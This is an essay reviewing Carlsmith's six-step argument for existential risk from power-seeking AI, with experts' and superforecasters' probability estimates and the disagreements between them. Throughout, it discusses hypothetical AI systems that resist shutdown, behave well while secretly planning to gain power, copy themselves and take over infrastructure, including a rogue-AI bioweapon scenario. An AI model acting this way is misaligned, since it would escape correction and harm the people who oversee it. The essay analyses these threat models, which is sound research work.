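# Where experts part ways in the argument for AI catastrophe

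## The argument in six steps

Existential risk from AI is the risk that advanced AI systems kill everyone or permanently deprive humanity of control over its future. Some of the field's best-known scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, take it seriously, but there is little agreement about how large it is. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), a review of the arguments for philosophers, describes a small group who expect extinction by default, others who think catastrophe is unlikely but worth working to prevent, and others who doubt the risk is even that serious.

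The argument is about disasters caused by AI systems themselves, rather than by people misusing AI, for instance to build a weapon. It goes roughly like this. Companies and governments will build AI systems that make plans and act on them, because such systems are useful. Developers train these systems rather than writing their goals in directly, so some systems will end up with goals nobody intended. Some of these will try to get more money and computing power and to stop people from switching them off, because doing so helps with almost any goal. If they are capable enough, or there are enough of them, they will succeed, and people won't get control back.

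Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, turned this story into six premises and assigned a probability to each. He released a draft in April 2021, and the version most people cite is Carlsmith (2022), *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Even a critic such as Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, treats it as a leading formulation of the argument.

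### What kind of AI, and what kind of failure

The premises concern what Carlsmith calls an APS system: an AI with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Strategic awareness means that this model is accurate enough for the system to work out the effects of gaining or keeping power over people. For example, the system could work out what would happen if it tried to stop humans from turning it off, about as well as a person could. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, plans in this sense but lacks strategic awareness, because it models only the game.

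None of this requires consciousness, superintelligence or one system that can do everything. Several narrow programs could make up an APS system if together they planned a company's strategy the way a chief executive does.

The failure that worries Carlsmith is misaligned power-seeking, in which an AI gains or keeps power in ways its designers did not intend. Misaligned behaviour comes from a problem with a system's objectives. A trading program that loses money because it misjudged a share price is incompetent but not misaligned, because its objective was fine. Carlsmith's example of misalignment is a system running an electrical grid that should supply two towns but, in certain storms, supplies only one because its objectives are flawed. That could do a lot of harm, but the harm would be limited to the grid. The system would be seeking power if it hacked into other computers to help with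 its calculations, or resisted engineers who tried to take it off the job. This is more dangerous because the system is working against correction.

The usual reason to expect a flawed objective to lead there is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek many of the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. In an example from Bales and colleagues, an AI whose only goal is to prove theorems could still use money to hire research assistants or rent computers. Carlsmith treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim about what to expect by default, and allows that training might prevent it. He also lists it among the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead.

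Thorstad thinks the usual defences of the claim establish too little. Money would serve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. So showing that power is useful to an AI doesn't show that the AI would pursue it, let alone to the point of disempowering everyone. Carlsmith partly answers this by pointing out that most people don't try to found a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque, so human restraint may owe a lot to how hard power is to get. The comparison with humans is therefore reassuring only if AI systems face similar limits or have similar scruples.

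The last term, existential catastrophe, means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Carlsmith takes the idea loosely from the philosopher Toby Ord.

### The six premises

Each premise after the first assumes that all the earlier ones are true, and the deadline for the whole sequence is 2070.

1. *Timelines.* It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems by 2070. Carlsmith rests this on his own forecast and on work by colleagues, including a model by Ajeya Cotra that extrapolated from trends in machine learning and put more than 65% on transformative AI by that date. Forecasts have moved earlier since. The forecasting site Metaculus had a median of 2038 for the first publicly known AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI at human level across the board) in April 2021, and Bales and colleagues found 2032 for a similar question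 in January 2024.

2. *Incentives.* There are strong incentives to build APS systems. Running a business or a research programme mostly consists of modelling the world and picking actions that lead to a wanted result, so AI that can't do this is much less useful. Carlsmith counts it as an incentive, too, if APS systems are just the cheapest route to something people want. His main doubt is that collections of specialised tools might do the work instead, and he thinks people have a poor record of guessing which human abilities a task requires of a machine.

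3. *Alignment difficulty.* It is much harder to build APS systems that would not engage in misaligned power-seeking in actual use than to build ones that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway. One reason is that developers reward a stand-in for what they want: an AI that earned points for hitting blocks along a boat-race course learned to circle and hit the same blocks forever. Another is that a system can do well in training for the wrong reason. If a green arrow marks the exit of every training maze, the system may learn to look for green arrows. On the other side, training hard against visible power-seeking might go a long way.

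4. *High-impact failures.* Some deployed APS systems meet situations in which they seek power in misaligned ways, and together they do more than $1 trillion of damage in 2021 dollars. That is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. If tempting but misaligned systems exist, then many actors could deploy them, some will be careless, and competition will push the others along. Against this, smaller accidents should come first and give people time to react, and nobody wants to be responsible for a trillion-dollar mistake.

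5. *Disempowerment.* The power-seeking grows until it has permanently disempowered more or less all of humanity. The systems might copy themselves, coordinate well and take over automated infrastructure, in a world that has already failed to contain a very costly problem. But a trillion dollars of damage is a long way from the end of human control, and people have managed to hold back some dangerous technologies before.

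6. *Catastrophe.* This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith says little in defence of this premise. He doubts that intelligence by itself leads a system to good values, so he expects a future that such systems chose to be worth far less. Someone more hopeful about what AI systems would do with the future could reject it.

### Multiplying the steps

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the assumption that another is true. To get the probability that several things all happen, you multiply conditional probabilities, using what textbooks call the chain rule:

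P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Each of the six steps contributes one factor to be multiplied. It may help to picture 1,000 possible futures, divided up according to Carlsmith's estimates, and at each step to remove the ones where the premise fails.

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Futures left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 650 |
| Incentives | 80% | 520 |
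| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 208 |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 135 |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 54 |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 51 |

So 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%.

Each percentage in the middle column assumes that any earlier steps have already happened. The 40% for Disempowerment, for example, applies only to the 135 futures in which AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith's overall figure for AI disempowering humanity by this route by 2070 is 5.4%. Filling in the column properly means imagining a world where the earlier steps have happened and considering what else would be true of it. Carlsmith puts High-impact failures as high as 65% because he is picturing a world where people are already building tempting, misaligned systems.

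He considered the result tentative. His central estimate varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. Using low and high guesses for every step gave totals from about 1% to 40%. The product is a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen even if some of the six premises were false, and he would have added a percentage point or two for that. He also worried that people rarely give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises lowers the total (a version of what critics call the multiple-stage fallacy). He restated the argument in three premises and again got about 5%, but this is a weak check because he deliberately kept his numbers consistent across versions.

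In May 2022 he raised his overall figure to more than 10%. The report gives the new total but keeps the six old percentages, so readers can't tell which ones he would change. Even with Timelines and Incentives both at 100%, the other four figures multiply to only 9.9%. Faster AI progress alone therefore can't quite account for the increase, unless he was also giving more weight to catastrophes that don't fit the six steps.

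The 5% is a product estimate, a probability for the whole argument found by multiplying the conditional probabilities of its steps. A direct estimate is the probability a person gives the final outcome when asked about it in one question. Carlsmith has since given something closer to a direct estimate in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), written as he left for a job at the AI company Anthropic. He gave a "double-digit" probability that the technology such companies are building destroys humanity's entire future. That estimate has no end date and no steps, so it isn't strictly comparable with the 5%.

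The same person can give quite different answers by the two methods, so it is useful to collect both. Open Philanthropy paid the forecasting company Good Judgment to collect both from superforecasters, people whose forecasts in earlier tournaments were unusually accurate. They put probabilities on Carlsmith's premises and also answered a separate question about AGI causing extinction or permanently limiting humanity's potential. Their earlier forecasts were mostly on questions that resolved within a few years, so it is unclear how far their good record carries over to forecasts about 2070.

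### Finding the disagreement

Carlsmith used numbers because phrases like "significant risk" make it hard to disagree productively. If one person puts the total risk at 5% and another at 50%, they can't tell from the totals alone why they disagree. By comparing their views on each step, they can look for the crux, a question whose answer would change a person's view of the final conclusion.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah put his own probabilities on the steps before looking at Carlsmith's figures. He reported in the Alignment Newsletter that he got 3%, then decided his probability for High-impact failures was too low and thought 4% was closer. He attributed most of the remaining gap with Carlsmith to his own greater optimism about possible remedies, but called the gap tiny compared with the uncertainty in the whole subject.

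People can also disagree about the steps and still reach the same total. Someone who accepts four of Carlsmith's numbers but puts Timelines at 95% and Alignment difficulty at 27% ends up at about 5%, as Carlsmith did in 2021. But if APS systems became feasible next year and no other number changed, Carlsmith's 2021 figures would give 7.9%, and the other person's would give 5.3%.

More is at stake in Thorstad's dispute. He argues against instrumental convergence, which supports both Alignment difficulty and High-impact failures, but his paper doesn't contest Timelines or Incentives. Part of his case is that modern language models understand human morality well. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer fast, and asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.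 Carlsmith had argued earlier that understanding is the easy part, since capable systems will need it anyway, and that the hard part is getting a system to pursue what people want for its own sake.

The refusal is decent evidence that the model understands. It is weaker evidence about what a far more capable system would do with a real opportunity, because a system with other goals would have good reason to give the same answer. Thorstad himself notes that such a system would hardly announce its plans. The two of them disagree mostly about whether training that produces the understanding also tends to produce the goal. That question belongs to Alignment difficulty, and a better forecast of when APS systems will arrive would not settle it.

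## Twelve reviewers judge each step

Open Philanthropy asked people to review the draft of Carlsmith's report, and twelve agreed to make their reviews public. Reviewers were asked for a rough probability for each of the six premises in order, assuming the earlier ones were true, and then for an overall probability. Carlsmith (2021) published the answers in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, with a spreadsheet of the numbers and his replies to some of the reviewers. The table runs from the lowest overall probability to the highest.

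| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous 2 | >99% | 50% | – | >80% | well under 1% | well under 0.1% | <0.001% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
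| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| *Carlsmith* | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
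| Soares | 85% | – | – | – | – | – | >77% |

Soares worked with a three-step version of the argument, so only his Timelines figure fits the columns. Thorstad, Wallace, Tarsney and Levinstein are philosophers. Garfinkel, Nanda, Kokotajlo and Soares work on AI safety or governance, Lifland is a forecaster, and Aschenbrenner described himself as less immersed in the debate. Anonymous 1 is a software engineer on an AI research team, and Anonymous 2 is an academic computer scientist.

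### How far apart they are

One or two people account for a lot of the spread, though less so for Timelines.

- *Timelines* runs from 10% (Wallace) to above 99% (the computer scientist). Three reviewers gave 30% or less and four gave 77% or more, so the group would still be split without those two.
- *Incentives* runs from 20% to 90%. Without Thorstad the lowest figure is 50%.
- *Alignment difficulty* runs from 0.1% to 80%. Without Thorstad the lowest figure is Garfinkel's 15%.
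- *High-impact failures* runs from 10% to 95%. The software engineer gave the 10%, expecting smaller accidents to teach people enough to prevent big ones. The next lowest figure is 30%.
- *Disempowerment* runs from well under 1% to 95%. Only Thorstad and the computer scientist went below 20%.
- *Catastrophe* runs from 50% to 98%, apart from the computer scientist, who may have misread the premise. Thorstad and Kokotajlo, who are near opposite ends of the table, both gave 98%.

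The totals can mislead about what a reviewer believes. Wallace's total is only 2% mostly because he gives APS systems a 10% chance of being feasible by 2070, not because he doubts the danger. His next four numbers multiply to 17%, compared with about 8% for Carlsmith, so Wallace would be more worried than Carlsmith if both became certain that APS systems were coming.

Thorstad's total is so low almost entirely because of two figures, his 0.1% for Alignment difficulty and his 0.5% for Disempowerment. Replacing each with Carlsmith's 40% raises the total 32,000-fold, to 0.7%, which is close to Garfinkel's and Aschenbrenner's totals.

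Nine reviewers gave a probability for each of the six steps. For eight of them, the product of the six is within a percentage point of their stated total. Kokotajlo put the total at 65%, though his steps multiply to about 44%. The questionnaire covered catastrophes in which all six premises hold, and a consistent total for those must equal the product. But the spreadsheet's column is for the overall chance of doom, so the extra 21 points may be for catastrophes that happen some other way. Kokotajlo also worried about splitting the argument into stages, and he may have trusted his overall judgement more than his six separate ones.

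Twelve invited opinions are a poor guide to what experts in general think. Open Philanthropy approached some reviewers because it expected them to disagree with the report, in either direction. Others came through the Global Priorities Institute, a philosophy and economics centre in Oxford, and few were mainstream machine-learning researchers. The reviewers had also seen Carlsmith's numbers. Four of them gave exactly his 80% for Incentives, so some of the agreement on that step may be anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already seen. The answers are also getting old, especially for Timelines, because Carlsmith posted ten of the reviews in December 2021 and the other two in October 2022 and July 2023.

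The reviewers' reasons have held up better than their probability estimates. Four of the reviews are worth discussing at length because each reviewer disagrees with Carlsmith at a different point in his argument.

### Thorstad: nobody has shown that AI would seek this much power

Thorstad's review asked for a positive argument for instrumental convergence, and he has since written papers on why he thinks the existing ones fail. Thorstad separates three claims that he thinks people tend to run together:

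- *Goal Realization:* some things, such as power, would help with a wide range of goals.
- *Goal Pursuit:* a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:* they would pursue them so far that success would mean permanently disempowering humanity.

Carlsmith's conclusion needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, and Thorstad thinks the usual arguments mostly support Goal Realization.

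Misalignment comes in degrees, so saying that AI systems will be misaligned, and that misaligned systems will seek too much power, does not by itself close the gap. A system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned but not dangerous. The argument needs systems that give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or that value something else enough to outweigh it. Thorstad accepts that training produces smaller failures. For example, an agent rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes put a bucket over its head, and an agent trained to open chests with keys began collecting keys. But these were very simple systems, and he expects models trained on most of human knowledge to make such mistakes less often.

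Other researchers have looked for a mathematical proof. In the best-known attempt, from 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues model an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. They define the power of a state s as

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in s, and V\* is the value of the best course of action starting there. E is the average over the rewards the agent might have. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward the agent already has for being in s, and the fraction in front stops the figure from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Power here therefore means being well placed to get whatever the agent turns out to want.

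Turner and colleagues then prove that states with more options tend to have more power. More exactly, suppose the futures reachable from one state include a relabelled copy of those reachable from another. Then, if you shuffle the rewards among the states in every possible way, the first state has more power than the second at least as often as it has less.

For example, an agent can shut down for good, or enter a room and settle in either of two places. There are six ways to assign rewards of 3, 2 and 1 to these three outcomes. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of them, so the agent does better by staying on in the other four. If the room had nine places, shutdown would be best in only a tenth of the possible assignments. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents of this kind would tend to avoid shutdown, and conjecture that they would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

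One of Thorstad's three objections is that the theorem is about the wrong thing. An agent that wants to save the whales also does better if it stays switched on, and it has "power" in the theorem's sense if it is well placed to save them. Turner and colleagues only conjecture the step from there to taking everyone else's resources.

Another objection is that counting states gives odd results. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states called Dreamland, where the agent can count sheep but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, it offers more options than the room does, so by the same theorem most agents would tend to go there. If they would, adding a Dreamland would be an easy fix for the danger. If a clever agent would instead notice that Dreamland's states are all much the same, then counting states is not a good way to predict what it would do.

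The most important objection seems to be that training doesn't shuffle rewards at random. Thorstad, for example, would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If you add blackmail and murder to his options, most shufflings of his values favour a crime, but that doesn't make him any more likely to have become a criminal.

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) also criticises an older model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares, who also appears at the bottom of the table. Their agent divides resources among regions of the universe and will drain a region it is indifferent to. Thorstad objects that such models make the agent clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to represent the reasons against doing so. They also assume almost nothing about the people who design it.

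These arguments are strong against the theorems, but they give much weaker support for an estimate of 0.1%. If nobody has shown that training tends to produce dangerous goals, the natural response is to be unsure, and 0.1% is a very confident estimate. Thorstad's positive evidence is mostly that language models understand morality, which Carlsmith already expected of capable systems.

Carlsmith now counts the discussion of instrumental convergence among the weakest parts of his report. He thinks there is no very clean argument for expecting dangerous power-seeking from AI systems that could not take over easily, only a list of difficulties that gets more worrying as takeover gets easier.

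### Garfinkel: training against power-seeking may be easy

Garfinkel accepts more of the theory than Thorstad does and still gives Alignment difficulty only 15%. In *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021), he agrees that the best plan for the vast majority of possible objectives would involve harmful ways of gaining power, but he doubts that much follows from this about the systems people would actually train.

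He gives the example of a toy car that can leave its engine off, or turn it on and then choose among several speeds. Only one possible future has the engine off, so turning it on is better for almost any objective defined over the car's movements. But if people give negative feedback whenever the engine starts, the car soon learns to leave it off. Adding thousands of speeds would make the engine useful for far more objectives without making the training harder.

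One reply is that a real system would have many ways of gaining power, and training could only cover some of them. A system punished for going through doors marked EXIT in green paint might still go through one marked in red. Garfinkel accepts this, but thinks the same kind of failure would have to be enormous for a system consistently punished for any violence or coercion to go on to conquer the world.

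He also considers whether people could accidentally train a dangerous AI by rewarding the wrong behavior. In one experiment, human judges rewarded a system that only appeared to grasp an object. But for this process to turn a helpful assistant into an AI capable of conquest, the judges would have to keep rewarding all its clumsy attempts at conquest along the way.

A system could be misaligned without hurting anyone. Suppose it learns to rate violence as very bad and to avoid the one fire exit in its training environment. In a new building, it uses other fire exits against its designers' wishes but still harms nobody. Carlsmith found this example useful. He suggested that an AI that gives too little weight to a rule like "don't use the fire exit" has less reason to seek power than one that aims for the wrong outcome.

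Humans are a common example of where training can lead, since evolution produced creatures that seek power. Garfinkel doesn't find this example very worrying. Violence was often advantageous in human evolution, whereas developers would almost never reward an AI for murder and might regularly reward it for letting people switch it off. Even with our history, most people consider many violent acts nearly unthinkable.

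Carlsmith agrees that this might work, and calls it one of his main sources of optimism. But he worries less about people rewarding visibly bad behaviour than about them rewarding good behaviour with bad reasoning behind it. If a system behaves well because it is planning to get power later, the reward strengthens the planning too. Banning particular acts might also leave close substitutes, so that a system trained not to kill people freezes them instead. And developers want some kinds of power-seeking, such as learning useful information.

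Garfinkel points out that a couch potato who spends most days playing video games still makes plans and understands how the world works, so planning and strategic awareness can exist without ambition. Carlsmith replies that the hard part is building a couch potato that also beats humans at science, hacking and military strategy, though he admits that plenty of good scientists are a bit like couch potatoes.

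Garfinkel thinks planning could weaken his own case. If a system plans with an internal model that people can't read, people may never see, and so never punish, its clumsy early attempts to seek power. This seems to be the main reason his estimate is 15% and Carlsmith's is 40%. Both are fairly hopeful about removing power-seeking that people can see, but Carlsmith puts more weight on the kind they can't.

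### Aschenbrenner: people would correct a rogue AI, or could live with it

In his answers to *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Aschenbrenner (2021) used Carlsmith's numbers for Incentives, Alignment difficulty and High-impact failures. He had later timelines than Carlsmith, but his main disagreements were about what happens after an AI goes wrong. His overall estimate was 1.3% with Carlsmith's figure for Timelines and 0.5% with his own.

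He expects dangerous systems to appear in a world already full of capable AI, which people would use to fight back. He compares these systems to China, which has the brainpower of 1.4 billion people, a huge army and, in his view, badly misaligned goals. Competition keeps China in check, and governments could also stop shipments of computer chips or fire missiles at data centres. For AI systems to overcome these defences, he thinks, many of them would have to fail in the same way and deceive people together for years.

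Carlsmith answers that rivalry between powerful agents does not by itself help anyone weaker. Humans compete with each other, and chimpanzees are still at our mercy. A world of evenly matched AI systems, each maximising clicks on a different website, could be just as bad for people. People need to stay competitive themselves. If they can't build AI that is both aligned and competitive, Carlsmith thinks their other advantages would at best give them more time.

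He also doesn't think the systems need to conspire. If nobody has worked out how to align APS systems, everyone who builds one will have the same problem. Controlling chips may also help less than Aschenbrenner hopes, because running a trained system takes much less computing power than training it.

Aschenbrenner gives two arguments for his 50% on Catastrophe. The first is that people would fight hard against an AI with terrible goals and would probably win, so an AI that did end up in charge would more likely have goals that were only slightly off. For example, it might maximise GDP and neglect the opera. He compares this to the party you didn't vote for taking office.

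But this only works if correction is easy. If people can't stop the terrible systems either, there is no reason to expect the surviving ones to be mild. Carlsmith thinks that in most futures that get this far, people wanted to stop the takeover and couldn't. Aschenbrenner also says that his 20% for Disempowerment already leaves out most of the mild cases, so he has to rely mainly on his other argument to halve the probability again at the next step.

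One reviewer argues that AI systems may have perfectly good values of their own. Evolution is a crude process and still produced creatures with a sophisticated morality, so training might do the same. Carlsmith sees no reason to expect a system trained to maximise clicks to end up with anything like human morality. He thinks what is worth pursuing depends a lot on what humans in particular happen to care about. Better evidence about AI wouldn't fully settle the disagreement, because part of it is about ethics.

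### Soares: 77% in three steps

Soares, who was then running the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, is at the other extreme. Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, used a shorter version of the argument from the report's appendix:

- 85% that APS systems become feasible by 2070
- 95% that aligning them is much harder than building misaligned ones that people would be tempted to deploy
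- 95% that the deployed ones disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale

That makes 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 77%, compared with Carlsmith's figure of about 5%. Soares also gave off-the-cuff estimates for the original six steps (85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%), which multiply to 69%. He thought both results were too low, partly because he believes that multiplying many steps tends to push the answer down.

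Soares argued for short timelines because AI had already done most of what people once cited as proof that it was far off, such as recognising images and playing Go, and critics could no longer name the next obstacle. Carlsmith thought this might just show how poorly people understood the problem. He compared it to brain emulation, where fifty years of good neuroscience may have covered less than half the distance. Forecasts have since moved toward Soares's shorter timelines.

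Soares thinks the second step holds if alignment takes longer than the time between one team building a dangerous system and someone deploying one. He doesn't claim that alignment is extraordinarily hard, but to him "maybe it won't be very hard" sounds like "maybe my code won't have bugs".

He also expects people to handle the situation badly. A developer might catch its system planning to kill everyone and retrain it until the plans stop showing up in tests. Or it might release a system it knows to be unsafe because a foreign government already has a copy and is using it more recklessly.

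Carlsmith could imagine the case with the foreign government. He found the other case less likely because he thinks the head of an AI company who saw such plans would react much more strongly. More generally, he expects developers, helped by earlier AI, to spend years working with systems advanced enough to show the real problem, and to learn from limited real-world use before handing over more control.

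On the third step, Aschenbrenner and Soares drew opposite conclusions from the pandemic. Aschenbrenner saw that countries had halted a vaccine over tiny risks and refused to run trials that might have delivered one months earlier. He concluded that people would be quick to shut down a dangerous AI. Soares called Covid a $10 trillion warning shot and said the world still hadn't banned gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, even though only a handful of academics were defending it. He doubted that the world would do better against a hugely profitable industry.

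Both examples have some merit. A regulator can hold back a vaccine by withholding approval, but a worldwide ban needs many governments to act together. Stopping one AI product looks more like the vaccine case, while stopping everyone from building dangerous systems looks more like the worldwide ban. Carlsmith found Soares's example fairly compelling, but pointed to the strong reactions to the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

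He then described a much worse accident, in which a rogue AI crashes the financial system and kills 50 million people with a biological weapon. People regain control only by turning off the internet and destroying huge numbers of computers. He could imagine this leading to research bans, and even to countries threatening to bomb each other's computing centres. Soares agreed that an accident like that might be enough, but he didn't expect one, because he thought very few systems could do that much damage without also being able to kill everyone.

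The disagreement here is partly about how smoothly AI's abilities grow. Soares expects jumps, arguing that understanding 90% of what you need to build a working nanomachine doesn't get you 90% of its effects. Carlsmith's example of gradual progress is the aeroplane, which at first flew only a few hundred feet and took years to get across the Atlantic.

Carlsmith thought the gap between his 5% and Soares's 77% came from many modest differences that added up. He saw himself as somewhat more hopeful than Soares about timelines, the difficulty of alignment and the competence of governments, among other things.

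He partly agreed that the range between a very costly accident and the end of human control is narrow. He told Soares he had been thinking about changing his figure for Disempowerment, since the futures with a trillion dollars of damage might overlap more with the futures where AI takes over completely. Raising that figure from 40% to 80% and leaving the others unchanged gives 10.3%, which could account for the new total he later added to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*.

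## Superforecasters answer the same six questions

Twenty-one superforecasters also reviewed the report for the forecasting company Good Judgment. They completed a survey that Carlsmith describes as very similar to the one the twelve earlier reviewers completed. Good Judgment classed ten of the superforecasters as AI experts and eleven as non-experts.

The FTX Future Fund, a foundation tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, started the project in 2022. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy took over with a $231,000 contract.

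In September 2022 the 21 forecasters answered alone. Good Judgment then posted the questions on a platform where they could challenge each other and revise their answers, and other superforecasters joined in. A last round of updates followed in May 2023. The final figures are the medians of everyone's latest forecasts.

| Step | Carlsmith | 21 forecasters alone, September 2022 | Larger group, May 2023 |
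|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Stated total | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The final group of superforecasters was more convinced than Carlsmith of the first three steps and much less convinced of the last three. Out of 1,000 imagined futures, the first three steps hold in 418 by the group's median estimates and in 208 by Carlsmith's. The fourth step, High-impact failures, reduces these to 104 and 135, so the superforecasters and Carlsmith roughly agree on how likely misaligned AI is to do a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. The fifth step, Disempowerment, cuts the superforecasters' 104 futures to 5 and Carlsmith's 135 to 54.

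The superforecasters' skepticism differs from Thorstad's and Garfinkel's. Both gave low figures for Alignment difficulty, whereas the superforecasters think it more likely than not that safe systems will be much harder to build. They are closer to Aschenbrenner, who used Carlsmith's number for that step but disagreed with him about what happens after an AI goes wrong.

### How much each step adds to the gap

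Carlsmith's six probabilities multiply to 5.1%, about 25 times the 0.21% from multiplying the superforecasters' final medians. The breakdown below is this report's own calculation from the published figures, not Good Judgment's or Carlsmith's.

The method is to divide Carlsmith's figure by the superforecasters' figure at each step. Because each total is a product, the six ratios multiply to give the ratio of the totals:

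0.81 × 0.89 × 0.69 × 2.6 × 8 × 2.4 ≈ 25

A ratio below 1 means the superforecasters gave the higher number, so that step narrows the gap. Taking logarithms turns the ratios into shares of the gap, since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Base-2 logarithms are convenient because they count doublings. A ratio of 8 is three doublings, and a ratio of 25 is about 4.6.

| Step | Carlsmith's figure divided by the superforecasters' | Doublings | Share of the gap |
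|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 0.81 | −0.3 | −6% |
| Incentives | 0.89 | −0.2 | −4% |
| Alignment difficulty | 0.69 | −0.5 | −12% |
| High-impact failures | 2.6 | 1.4 | 30% |
| Disempowerment | 8 | 3.0 | 65% |
| Catastrophe | 2.4 | 1.2 | 27% |
| All six | 25 | 4.6 | 100% |

Disempowerment accounts for about two thirds of the gap, more than High-impact failures and Catastrophe combined. The first three steps narrow the gap. If the superforecasters had used Carlsmith's numbers for those steps, their product would have been half as large.

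With logarithms, raising Disempowerment from 5% to 40% counts as three doublings, whatever order you change the numbers in. In percentage points, its effect depends on the order. If you start from the superforecasters' medians and change Disempowerment first, the product rises by about 1.5 points. If you change the other five steps first, the same change adds 4.5 points.

The size of the gap depends a lot on the round. The September 2022 medians multiply to 0.9%, about a sixth of Carlsmith's product. But Disempowerment accounts for 62% of that smaller gap, almost the same share as in May 2023.

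### Why the middle steps got such low numbers

The forecasters disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. For High-impact failures, individual answers in September 2022 ranged from 0.001% to 100%. AI Expert #8 was certain of both Incentives and Alignment difficulty, but gave only a 0.001% chance that deployed systems would do a trillion dollars of damage. Holding all three views requires extreme confidence that people would keep dangerous systems out of use or catch them early. Non-expert #6 was also certain that alignment would be hard, and thought the damage was certain too.

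The superforecasters agreed a bit more on Disempowerment. Only three of the 21 gave it a probability at or above Carlsmith's 40%, and the highest was 70%.

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a later paper, helps explain what would make people with low estimates more worried. The skeptics, who were mostly superforecasters, tended to rank new lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways as their top cruxes. The concerned group's top cruxes were mostly about alignment and alignment research. This fits Good Judgment's numbers, in which skepticism begins after the question on Alignment difficulty.

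However, the two skeptical cruxes don't apply equally to Disempowerment, because by that step the demonstration has already happened, at great expense. It is still uncertain whether the systems have the means to overpower everyone and whether people could still stop them.

Another common argument uses base rates, meaning how often something has happened in similar cases. New technologies have very rarely threatened to wipe out humanity, so the starting estimate for any new one should be low. This is a reasonable way to begin on the whole question, but it is less useful for Disempowerment, because no past technology has schemed against its owners and done that much damage. Some people who work on AI risk say the arrival of a smarter species is the better comparison, which would give a much higher starting estimate. Most of the disagreement is then about which comparison to use.

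The superforecasters may also have been picturing weaker AI than Carlsmith was. They separately forecast when AGI would exist, and their May 2023 medians were 12% by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Yet they gave an 80% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070. Both answers can be right, because an APS system needs to beat the best humans only at some important tasks, but Carlsmith wondered whether the definitions differ enough to justify such a large gap. Taken at face value, the medians imply that in at least half of the futures where APS systems are feasible by 2070, AGI does not exist by then. A rogue AI would be easier to contain in those futures.

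The 2070 deadline matters too, since a takeover in 2085 counts as a failure of the argument even if people built the dangerous systems in 2065. The superforecasters answered a separate question with a 2200 deadline. Assuming AGI by 2070, they gave a 6% chance that people would lose control of it and that this would cause human extinction or drastically curtail humanity's potential.

Their stated total of 1% becomes about 1.3% if you assume that APS systems are feasible by 2070. The 6% is nearly five times higher, but it is for a question that involves stronger AI, allows another 130 years, and doesn't require the catastrophe to follow Carlsmith's six steps. So some of the doubt about Disempowerment may be doubt that it would happen by 2070.

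### Whether losing control is a catastrophe

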